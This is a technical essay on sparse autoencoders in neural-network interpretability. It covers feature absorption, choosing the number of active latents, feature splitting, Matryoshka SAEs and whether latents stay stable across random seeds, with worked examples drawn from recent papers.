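For Gaussian factors, f can be a rotation. For uniform factors between 0 and 1, f can convert each factor to a Gaussian, rotate, and convert back. For example, z = (0.9, 0.5) converts to (1.28, 0). Rotating by 45 degrees gives (0.91, 0.91), and converting back gives (0.82, 0.82). The new factors are still uniform and independent, but each mixes both of the old ones. This doesn't contradict Comon's theorem, because f is nonlinear here and ICA allows only linear mixing. If a network's features add up linearly, an SAE has an advantage over disentanglement methods,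 but the proof doesn't cover the nonlinear case.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets, and found that random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They could not identify the well-disentangled models without labels. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) reasonably adds that real data may have structure the theorem ignores, so some models might naturally settle on the true factors. But anyone who relies on this is making an assumption about the data and should be able to state it.

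### Three colours and three shapes

A small example from Leask and colleagues shows the problem with an unknown size and sparsity. Suppose a network represents objects that are red, green or blue, and are circles, squares or triangles. It has six directions, one for each colour and one for each shape, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The activation for a blue square is "blue" + "square".

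An SAE with six latents can match these directions, and every object then needs two active latents. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, so every object needs just one. Both reconstruct every object perfectly, but they differ in the sparsity term, which in many SAEs is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' strengths. With separate latents, the L1 penalty for a blue square is 1 + 1 = 2. With a combined latent of length 1, it is √2, or about 1.41, because the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors has length √2. (Researchers have to fix the length of the dictionary's directions, since otherwise longer directions would allow arbitrarily small strengths.) The combined latents also give a lower L0, the number of active latents. Training that minimises the loss will therefore replace "blue" and "square" with "blue square" if the dictionary has enough latents, even when colour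 and shape are independent.

Hillar and Sommer's theorem also applies to the nine latents, so it does not help. No two of them point in the same direction, and each occurs alone, so they are the only solution for *m* = 9 and *k* = 1.

The case for the six latents is weaker. If every object has exactly one colour and one shape, both at strength 1, adding any vector to all three colour directions and subtracting it from all three shape directions leaves every sum unchanged. For instance, we can subtract a sixth of each colour from every colour direction and add a sixth of each shape, then make the opposite change to the shape directions. "Blue" now contains small negative amounts of red and green. With directions rescaled to length 1, the L1 penalty for a blue square falls from 2 to 1.83, so even with six latents the penalty does not favour the clean solution.

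Two things limit the use of combined latents. First, if strengths vary independently, a combined latent no longer fits exactly. When "blue" is at 1 and "square" is at 0.5, the best fit using "blue square" alone leaves a squared error of 0.125. Second, combinations use up the dictionary quickly, since twenty colours and twenty shapes need 40 separate latents but 400 combined ones. The loss penalizes active latents but not dictionary size, which is one reason to consider description length instead of sparsity.

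### Features that imply other features

When one feature implies another, the sparsity penalty can distort the latents even without the larger dictionary that composition needs. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. In their sense, two features form a hierarchy if one, the child, is never present without the other, the parent. For example, the feature for the word "short" is never present without the feature for "starts with S".

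Their toy model has four features with perpendicular directions of length 1 in a space of 50 dimensions. Feature 0 is present on 25 per cent of inputs and each of the other three on 5 per cent, always at strength 1. They trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million samples. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. Then they changed one thing: feature 1 could occur only together with feature 0, though still on 5 per cent of inputs. The SAE now learned this:

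| Features present | One latent per feature | What the SAE learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 without 1 | latent 0 | latent 0 |
| 0 and 1 | latents 0 and 1 | latent 1 only |
| 2 | latent for 2 | latent for 2 |
| 3 | latent for 3 | latent for 3 |

Latent 1 now writes feature 0 and feature 1 together, and latent 0 fires for feature 0 except when feature 1 is present. Latent 0's encoder can do this by reading feature 0 minus feature 1, which gives 1 − 1 = 0 when both are present.

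With one latent per feature, the average L1 penalty per input is 0.25 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.40. After absorption, latent 0 is active on only 20 per cent of inputs, and latent 1 is active on 5 per cent with strength 1.41, so the penalty falls to 0.20 + 0.07 + 0.10 = 0.37. Reconstruction is still perfect. Absorption would fail if the features were independent, because feature 1 would usually occur without feature 0, and no latent would be left to represent it alone. So the wrong answer is possible here because feature 1 never occurs by itself. Hillar and Sommer's theorem requires that combination, among others.

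Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a language model using the first letters of words. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a labelled property from the activations, and compared them with the latents of Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models. In layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 looks like a detector for "starts with S". Its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, is 0.81 out of a possible 1. But it does not activate on the token "short", which the probe classifies correctly. Latent 1085 activates on "short" and its variants instead.

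Latent 1085's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, only about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the stream. Ablating latent 1085 damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than ablating any other latent did. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation, the effect disappeared. This is good evidence that the model uses a common direction for the first letter, and that the SAE has put part of that direction into a latent for a word.

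They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and a smaller number that they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The rate rose with larger dictionaries and with fewer active latents. Their count is probably too low, since it includes only cases where the main latents are completely off and a single other latent has by far the largest effect. Their method also can't detect absorption beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention has by then moved the information to another token. First letters form an unusually tidy hierarchy, and the rate is unknown for something like deception, which has no list of correct answers to check against. A latent that seems to track deception might also fail to activate on some deceptive inputs, and looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly would not reveal those failures.

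### The wrong number of active latents

Nobody knows how many features are active on a typical token, so researchers have to choose L0, the average number of latents active per token. Papers on SAEs usually plot reconstruction error against L0, treating any sufficiently low L0 as legitimate and the SAE with less error at the same L0 as better. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Sparse but Wrong* that this comparison can favor SAEs with incorrect latents. They mostly used BatchTopK SAEs, which keep only the strongest latents across a batch of inputs, so researchers can set the average L0 directly.

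In their smallest experiment, five features with perpendicular directions are each present on 40 per cent of inputs, so an average of two are present at once and the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 is positively correlated with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. They then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for features 1 to 4 each gained a positive component along feature 0's direction. When they made the correlations negative, that component was negative.

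To see why in a simplified case, suppose feature 0 is present on 40 per cent of all inputs but on 70 per cent of those with feature 1, and the budget leaves no room for feature 0's own latent. The constant offset can supply 0.4 of feature 0 on every input. The average amount on inputs with feature 1 is 0.7, so having latent 1 add another 0.3 lowers the expected squared error on those inputs from 0.30 to 0.21. If feature 0 were rarer than usual alongside feature 1, the error would be lowest if latent 1 subtracted some of feature 0. In both cases, latent 1 comes to reflect which other features are likely to be present with feature 1.

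A larger model had 50 features in 100 dimensions, random correlations and a true L0 of 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on 15 million samples:

| L0 of the SAE | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 | every latent affected, those for frequent features worst |
| 11 | all 50 features correct |
| 18 | many latents correct, others mixed |

With the correct L0, 15 million samples were plenty, which suggests that the theoretical figure of 448 billion is very pessimistic. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built by hand from the 50 true directions had an error of 4.88. Someone comparing dictionaries by plotting error against sparsity would therefore reject the correct one. When L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is provably not even a local minimum of the error, so gradient descent will not settle on it, wherever training starts. The mistake is also hard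 to undo by raising L0 later. An SAE whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 during training kept many wrong features, whereas one whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 still learned the right ones.

In a real model there are no true directions to compare with, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose using the average overlap (absolute cosine similarity) between pairs of latents' directions as a proxy. Latents that share bits of the same correlated features should overlap more. In the toy model, the proxy is lowest at the true L0. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rises sharply when L0 falls much below 200. SAEs near that point also did best on more than 100 tasks in which a probe classified text using a few latents. Many published SAEs have an L0 under 100, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most are too sparse.

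The toy results are convincing, but the figure of 200 for Gemma is less certain. The proxy favours directions that are close to perpendicular, and the main toy features are perpendicular by construction. For Gemma, the curve has a long, shallow bottom, so the proxy is better at ruling out low values than at choosing one, as its developers acknowledge. Labelled tests also gave lower values. In first-letter experiments on the same model, Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest latents at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the layers and 50 to 100 in the second, though they used SAEs of other sizes and warned against reading an optimum into the averages. There may be no single correct value. At an L0 of 750, some of Gemma's latents seemed to become purer while others became more mixed, as would be expected if each latent has its own proper threshold.

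If 200 is roughly right, the sparsest code may not be unique, even in the easier problem where the dictionary is known. A theorem by Donoho and Elad, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite, guarantees that if no two directions overlap by more than *r*, a code with fewer than (1 + 1/*r*)/2 active latents is the only one that sparse. Gemma 2 2B's stream has 2,304 dimensions, and 32,768 directions cannot fit in it without some pair overlapping by at least 0.02, so the guarantee covers at most 25 active latents. This limit is for the worst case, and codes with 200 may well be unique in practice.

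### Units that are not single directions

Everything so far assumes that a feature is a fixed direction with a variable strength. If a network's natural parts have some other form, an SAE will still return latents and may still reconstruct the activations well.

Some features may need more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped about 25,000 SAE latents from layer 7 of GPT-2 Small by the angles between their directions. The activations formed a circle in a few of the groups, those for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century. Circles for the days and months also appeared in Mistral 7B. The grouping depends on a threshold, which puts all latents in one group if it is too low and each latent in its own group if it is too high. A fairly wide range in between gives the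 circle of weekdays.

If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, two perpendicular axes describe them completely. But latent strengths can't be negative, so an SAE would need four latents, one for each end of each axis. The L1 penalty would then average about 1.27, compared with 1 if each day had its own latent. The penalty therefore favors seven separate latents, and only the angles between their directions show that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday. Each latent is easy to label, but its label gives no reason to look for the circle. If the network computes "two days after Monday" by rotating the circle, the plane is the better unit, and no axis within it is special. Engels and colleagues did not find many other clear examples, so it is unclear how much of a model has this form.

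A different problem arises when order matters. If a sentence's representation were just the sum of its words' vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would be identical. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, test an old proposal for solving it, in which each word (the filler) is multiplied by a vector for its position (the role):

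W(f₁⊗r₁ + f₂⊗r₂ + …) + b

The tensor product, ⊗, multiplies every entry of f by every entry of r and arranges the results in a grid. In an example that leaves out the verb, "cats" is (1, 0), "dogs" is (0, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). "Cats chase dogs" then becomes a grid with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and "dogs chase cats" becomes a grid with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). W and b turn the grid into an ordinary vector.

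McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to the representations of seven language models, then replaced the real representations with the formula's output. The models' behaviour changed little, if at all. The researchers could also edit a representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" by moving "clever" to the object, and the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. The formula still worked on sentences with "scientist" as the subject when all such sentences were left out of the fitting, which is hard to explain if the network stores each word-role pair separately.

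An SAE can express the same representation, because once W is fixed, "cats as subject" is a single direction. But it needs a latent for every pair. Ten thousand words in ten roles make 100,000 latents, while the formula needs 10,010 vectors, and nothing in the SAE's loss connects "cats as subject" with "cats as object". A pair missing from the training text gets no latent. The products may therefore be a better description, but they are not canonical. The researchers choose the roles in advance, and, as with the residual stream, one can apply any invertible matrix to all the filler vectors and let W undo it, so the fit does not determine the fillers' directions.

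A third proposal uses regions of input space instead of directions. In a network whose neurons use ReLU, every input switches each neuron on or off, and *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that all inputs with the same on/off pattern form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides. Within each region, the network computes a linear function plus a constant. The two-neuron network with the stream (*a*, *b*) has four such regions. Where only neuron 1 is on, as for the token (1, −1), the layer turns the stream into (5*a* + 2*b*, 4*a* + 3*b*). Where both are on, as for (1, 1), it gives (6*a* + 4*b*, 4*a* + 3*b*).

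*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) proposes these polytopes as the atoms of a network and groups of them as its molecules. It predicts that a polysemantic direction passes through several regions that each have one meaning, and that polytope boundaries follow boundaries in meaning. An SAE with a ReLU encoder cannot represent such a region with a single latent, because the region has several sides and each latent is active on one side of a single flat boundary. The region shows up, if at all, as a particular combination of latents.

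An advantage of polytopes is that the network's weights define them, so nobody has to choose a penalty or dictionary size. But a single layer with 512 ReLU neurons can have up to 2⁵¹² polytopes (about 10¹⁵⁴), so most will never contain a real input. To get a usable number of parts, researchers have to group polytopes, and they need a criterion for which ones belong together. Many language models also use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, so they lack the sharp boundaries that separate polytopes.

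## Whether the parts survive a change of dictionary size or random seed

Some of an SAE's settings, such as the size of its dictionary and the random seed that sets its initial weights, have nothing to do with the network under study. If the parts are in the network, they should not depend on these settings. A larger dictionary may contain more parts, but it should still contain the ones found with a smaller dictionary, and so should a dictionary of the same size trained from a different seed.

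Stability is an appealing criterion because we can apply it without knowing the right parts. We only need to run the tool twice and compare the results, which works for decompositions of the weights as well as for SAEs.

### Feature splitting and stitching

When the dictionary grows, several narrower latents often replace one broad latent, which is called feature splitting. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer transformer, a latent for base64 (a way of writing any data as letters and digits) split into three in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Larger dictionaries also contain entirely new latents. Templeton (2024), cited by Leask and colleagues, found latents for particular chemical elements that a smaller SAE did not represent.

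To separate the two cases, Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching. They take a latent from a large SAE and add its contribution to the reconstruction of a small one. If the error falls, the latent supplies information that the small SAE lacked, and they call it novel. If the error rises, the small SAE already represented the same information, and they call the latent a reconstruction latent. For example, if both SAEs write the direction d at strength 1, the stitched sum contains 2d. A reconstruction latent should replace its counterparts in the small SAE instead of being added alongside them.

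Trying every combination would take too long, so they sorted latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. On GPT-2 Small, latents whose closest counterpart had a cosine below 0.7 usually lowered the error. On Gemma 2 2B, the threshold was closer to 0.4.

They applied this to eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two on Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these activates on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest latent in the smallest SAE has a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all 657 latents to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10 per cent.

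The error was still falling at the largest dictionary size, so no dictionary in this range was clearly complete. The error went from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.21 with 49,152 and 1.14 with 98,304, while the number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44.

Some reconstruction latents in the larger SAE were close to several latents in the smaller one, which is the reverse of splitting. The larger SAE had combined features that the smaller one represented separately, as the sparsity penalty encourages. This is a bigger problem for the telescope picture than splitting is, because it means a larger dictionary isn't always more detailed.

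### Taking latents apart

If the latents of a large SAE are combinations, we should be able to decompose them. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their GPT-2 SAEs. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. It decomposed the latent for Albert Einstein into a sum of meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

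They checked these decompositions by giving GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the meta-latents active on a latent and asking which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73 per cent of 1,000 latents, against 20 per cent by chance. The test was fairly easy, since the four wrong answers were random latents. For example, meta-latents for science, fame and Germany would be enough to choose a latent for Einstein over one for rugby, but not over one for Max Planck.

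The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE similar in size to the meta-SAE. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from such an SAE, the meta-SAE's reconstruction became only slightly worse. To a considerable extent, then, the latents of the large dictionary are combinations of the latents of a small one.

How much this shows depends on the variance that the meta-SAE leaves unexplained. It explained 55.47 per cent of the variance of the decoder directions, so a typical direction of length 1 has an explained part of length about 0.74 and a remainder of length about 0.67. The explained part is too large to be an accident, since by a rough calculation four meta-latents could account for only about a tenth of the variance if the directions were random. But the remainder could be noise, general concepts that the meta-SAE had no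 room for, or something specific to Einstein that no sum of general concepts supplies. In the last case, the latent for Einstein might be atomic after all and merely point in a similar direction to related concepts. A larger meta-SAE would explain more of the variance, but deciding how large to make it raises the original problem again.

The evidence against completeness is therefore stronger than the evidence against atomicity. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a canonical dictionary and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task. The best size for their classification tasks varied across datasets.

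### Hierarchies and Matryoshka SAEs

One reply is that splitting reflects a real hierarchy. Small SAEs have latents for mathematical text in general, while larger ones have latents for particular kinds of mathematics. A network could well represent both, in which case the two dictionaries describe it at different levels of detail and neither is wrong. But the larger dictionary should then keep the broad latent alongside the narrow ones. In ordinary SAEs, the broad latent tends to disappear when a larger dictionary adds narrow ones, or to fail to fire on some of the text it should cover, as happens in feature absorption.

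Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are an attempt to keep every scale in one dictionary. As *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) explains, training requires a good reconstruction from several prefixes of the list of latents as well as from the whole list. For a prefix of length m, the reconstruction is

x̂ₘ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + b

and the loss includes the error of x̂ₘ for each chosen length m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ. The early latents have to manage without the later ones, which pushes them towards broad features.

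The four-feature example of absorption shows why this could work. Feature 1 occurred only together with feature 0, on 5 per cent of inputs, and absorption reduced the SAE's L1 penalty by about 0.03 per input. Suppose the first prefix contains only latent 0. If latent 0 stays off whenever feature 1 is present, the prefix reconstructs neither feature on those inputs, so its squared error there is 2 instead of 1. That raises the average error by 0.05, which is more than the reduction in penalty if error and penalty have equal weight.

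*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested the idea on synthetic data in which each feature could appear only if its parent did. A standard SAE showed absorption even with the right number of latents, and the Matryoshka SAE avoided it. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that on Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs showed substantially less absorption, splitting and composition than other kinds of SAE, with competitive reconstruction, though they do not eliminate these problems.

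This improvement weakens the argument from splitting, but researchers still make arbitrary choices about the prefix lengths and the total size. A latent can also be placed early because it removes a lot of error on its own, so its position depends on how often and how strongly it activates as well as how general it is. The loss also rewards a hierarchy even if the network doesn't have one.

### Matching dictionaries from different seeds

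Changing the seed is a cleaner test than changing the dictionary size. A larger dictionary may legitimately contain more parts, but two SAEs that differ only in their seed should learn the same ones.

Latents come in no particular order, so comparing two SAEs starts with pairing up their latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, computed the cosine similarity between every latent in one SAE and every latent in the other, then used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7.

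Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M with the same data in the same order but different random seeds, shared only 42 per cent of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. The share of latents without a match fell slowly as more seeds were added. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight.

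Many of these unshared latents had convincing descriptions. One activates on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 at predicting where it activates. The latent matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and activated on something unrelated. A single dictionary therefore leaves out many interpretable latents that another run would have produced.

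Stability depends heavily on the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK SAEs, which keep the *k* strongest latents on each token and have no L1 penalty. SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty were more stable, which partly explains why Leask and colleagues found close counterparts for 94 per cent of latents when they compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same size. Leask and colleagues also compared only decoder directions and allowed several latents to share a partner, though Paulo and Belrose found that allowing shared partners makes little difference in practice.

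A threshold of 0.7 excludes chance matches, since random directions in hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. But it is lenient about distinctions that matter. If "short" and "starts with S" have perpendicular directions of length 1, a latent for "short" alone and a latent that has absorbed "starts with S" have a cosine of 1/√2, or 0.71. They count as the same latent. ("Blue" and "blue square" would count as the same for the same reason.)

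Low agreement has several possible causes. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data will converge to the same latents as one trained on all of it, up to their order, under four conditions:

- Both runs minimise the same objective.
- The average loss on each sample converges to the loss on the whole population.
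- Training gets close to the minimum.
- Every minimum of the population loss has the same latents.

The last condition is identifiability. The proof assumes it, so more data alone doesn't guarantee agreement. Disagreement doesn't refute identifiability either, because it may result from training. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the many local minima of the SAE's loss.

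Too little training data is part of the explanation. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, an SAE's reconstruction was already close to the reference's, but only 2 per cent of latents matched the reference's under a strict criterion. After 50 million, 29 per cent did. Good reconstruction is therefore very poor evidence that an SAE's latents have stabilised, and short training runs exaggerate the instability.

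### Unstable latents in a shared subspace

With only two SAEs, one can't tell whether an unmatched latent rarely recurs or usually recurs and was missing by chance. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 with different seeds. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent with a similar decoder direction, again using a threshold of 0.7. On average, a latent recurred in about 75 per cent of them. They call a latent stable if it recurs in at least 95 per cent of the other runs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5 per cent.

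They also compared types of SAE, each with 16,384 latents. HierarchicalTopK is trained to reconstruct the activation from smaller selections of its active latents as well as from all of them, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.

| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
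| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

In this comparison, the more stable types reconstructed the activations less well. More training reduced the unstable share in TopK SAEs only until it levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

Unstable latents point in different directions from run to run, but they occupy nearly the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues found the main axes of the space spanned by one SAE's unstable latents and measured how well those axes captured the unstable latents of another SAE. The first SAE's axes did almost as well as the second SAE's own. The subspace is fairly large, however, with an effective dimension of about 60 per cent of GPT-2's 768, compared with 80 per cent for stable latents.

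A synthetic example shows how this can happen. Each data point was the sum of eight features, drawn from a set of 100 in a 32-dimensional space. Of the 100, 80 pointed in all sorts of directions and 20 lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the latents for the other 20 recurred with a probability of only about 0.25, because there are many ways to divide up a plane.

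A reproducible subspace with unstable latents can mean either that the subspace has no preferred axes or that it has them and the SAE can't find them. The first explanation may be right for something like the circle of weekdays, where no axis within the plane is special. In that case the plane is the real unit, and the unstable latents are harmless. But in the synthetic data, the 20 directions in the plane were real, and the SAEs missed them. Gerasimov and colleagues say that they have shown a sufficient mechanism for instability, and that some unstable latents in language models may have other causes.

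### Whether the important latents recur

Instability would matter less if it affected only unimportant latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found some support for this. They removed random groups of either stable or unstable latents from the reconstruction, making the unstable groups four times as large to compensate for those latents' lower frequency. Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions far more. Unstable latents also more often represented surface details such as word fragments.

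Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, seem to show the opposite. They set one latent at a time to zero in the SAE's reconstruction and defined its importance as how much the model's loss rose. In five models (GPT-2, Qwen 2.5 7B and three sizes of Pythia), only 5 to 11 per cent of the 50 most important latents recurred in another run, compared with 47 to 63 per cent of all latents in the dictionary.

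The cause is a peculiarity of the activations. On certain tokens, a few coordinates of the residual stream take enormous values. As a result, a single direction, the first principal component, accounts for 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of the models they studied. Call this direction v, and suppose that the SAE has to reconstruct c·v. One latent along v will do. So will two latents along (v + u)/√2 and (v − u)/√2, each at strength c/√2, where u is any direction perpendicular to v:

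c/2·(v + u) + c/2·(v − u) = c·v

The components along u cancel. There are infinitely many choices of u, and a TopK SAE's training objective doesn't favor any of them. It also doesn't favor one latent over two, as long as no more than k latents are active. Each seed therefore ends up with a different set of latents. An L1 penalty does favor the single latent, because the penalty is c for one latent and 1.41c for the pair.

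The example also shows why these latents look important. Removing one of the pair halves the signal along v and leaves an uncancelled component along u. Delisle and Tan tested the two effects separately in four models. Removing only the part of a latent's contribution perpendicular to v produced 88 to 100 per cent of the increase in loss caused by removing the whole latent. So most of the measured importance came from disturbing a cancellation that exists in the SAE and not in the network.

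Two interventions support this diagnosis. Adding an L1 penalty to the TopK SAEs on GPT-2 raised the recurrence of the top 50 from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent and barely changed sparsity or reconstruction. Subtracting the first principal component before training and adding it back afterwards raised recurrence to between 73 and 99.5 per cent in the affected models. Gemma 2 models, whose first principal component is less dominant, had little of the problem even without these changes.

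The two papers' findings are compatible. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the average effect of random groups, while Delisle and Tan looked at the very top of a ranking of individual latents. The latents that together reconstruct the first principal component make up only about 1 per cent of the dictionary. Across all latents, Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation (0.11 to 0.19) between importance and recurrence.

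The data probably differed too, even though both studies used GPT-2. Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.6 per cent of the variance in total and roughly 86 per cent outside the first principal component. Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK SAEs explained 89 per cent in total, which suggests that the first component accounted for much less of the variance in their setup.

The problem matters even if it affects only a few latents, because researchers who trace circuits often start from the top of this kind of ranking. Removing the principal component fixes only the top of the ranking. Across the whole dictionary, the share of latents that recur stays between 44 and 68 per cent.

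### Matching directions and matching effects

All of these studies match latents by direction, but two latents can write the same direction and activate on different inputs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) therefore compared how the network's output changes when a latent is ablated with how it changes when the latent's match is ablated. The experiments used SAEs with an L1 penalty on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two vision networks that turn an image into a list of vectors. A pair passes if the squared difference between the two changes is at most a quarter of the squared size of the change from ablating the original latent.

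Between 12 and 70 per cent of matched pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the size of the dictionary. Chance does not explain these passes, because none of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions or when Li shuffled the matches. But a high cosine did not guarantee a pass. In the middle layer of DINOv2, 208 of 512 pairs failed although their encoder and decoder cosines were both above 0.7.

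The arithmetic makes this less surprising. At the layer where the ablation takes place, the relative squared difference between two latents' contributions is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between their decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between their strengths across all the inputs, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. The best possible r is cρ, which gives 1 − (cρ)². To get this down to a quarter, cρ has to be at least 0.87. Two latents with a cosine of 0.7 differ by at least 0.51, even if they always activate together. The later layers can change the result, but this simple measure predicted the outcome at the output for all but about 1 per cent of pairs. The usual threshold for calling a latent "shared" is thus much too low if the purpose is to get the same intervention from either SAE.

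Li also tried to replace a latent with a combination of latents from the other SAE, which should work if the two SAEs only divide the same subspace differently. A weighted sum fitted over the whole second dictionary produced a good match for at most 11 of the weakly matched pairs in any setting, out of 544 to 2,048. This counts against the idea that instability is only a choice of axes. Two sets of latents can span the same space but activate on different inputs, and then no fixed combination of one set reproduces the other. But these were vision networks and the SAEs used only 4,000 images, so the test needs repeating on a language model.

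### Reproducible but wrong

Even perfect stability would not show that the parts are right. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. It has no random starting point, so it always gives the same answer for the same data, whether or not those directions are the right parts.

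Suppose the data come from two independent features with equal variance, along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The first principal component is (0.89, 0.45), halfway between the two features, and the second is (−0.45, 0.89), so neither component matches a feature. More data will make the estimates of these components more precise but won't bring them closer to the features, because principal component analysis requires perpendicular axes and the features are not perpendicular.

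SAEs can be consistently wrong for similar reasons. In the toy model of absorption, the solution with absorption has a lower loss than the correct one, so better training and more seeds make the error more reproducible. The same applies to SAEs with too few active latents, which mix correlated features, because the correlations are in the data and are therefore the same for every seed.

This leads to a conflict between criteria. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after a billion tokens of training, about 64 per cent of latents were stable with 64 active latents per token, about 56 per cent with 128, and almost none with 256. Someone who relied on stability would choose the sparsest of these SAEs. Yet about 200 active latents was best by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's overlap measure on Gemma 2 2B. The experiments are not directly comparable,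 but they show that we can't assume maximising stability will give a correct decomposition.

Changing how an SAE is trained can also easily increase its stability. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a small penalty on the SAE's weights. On Pythia 70M, the share of live latents that matched strictly across seeds rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. But the penalty also left most of the dictionary inactive, with only about 1,700 of 16,384 latents surviving at one sparsity setting. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit came from this reduction in size. The smaller dictionary may be an improvement, since adding the surviving latents to the model's activations changed its text in the expected way 13.0 per cent of the time, up from 6.3. But the penalty may also have removed real features that were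 hard to learn reliably.

At the extreme, giving every SAE the same starting weights can produce perfect agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned that all the Gemma Scope SAEs used the same seed, which probably helped an earlier study match their latents between layers. Li cites work that attributes the stability of another design, archetypal SAEs, to their initialisation.

Stability across seeds is still a useful criterion. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Many of the latents scored well on interpretability, but the share of stable latents fell sharply. Comparing seeds therefore revealed a failure that reading the latents' descriptions would have missed. Instability is a reason to distrust an individual latent, and finding that a latent is stable mainly removes that reason.

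### Agreement between separately trained networks

Two SAEs trained on the same network may find the same parts because of quirks in that network's activations. A stronger test is to retrain the network from a different random seed and check whether the same parts appear. Cosine similarity can't match parts across the two networks, because their residual streams can differ by a rotation. Researchers have to compare when the parts activate on the same inputs, or what happens when they are ablated.

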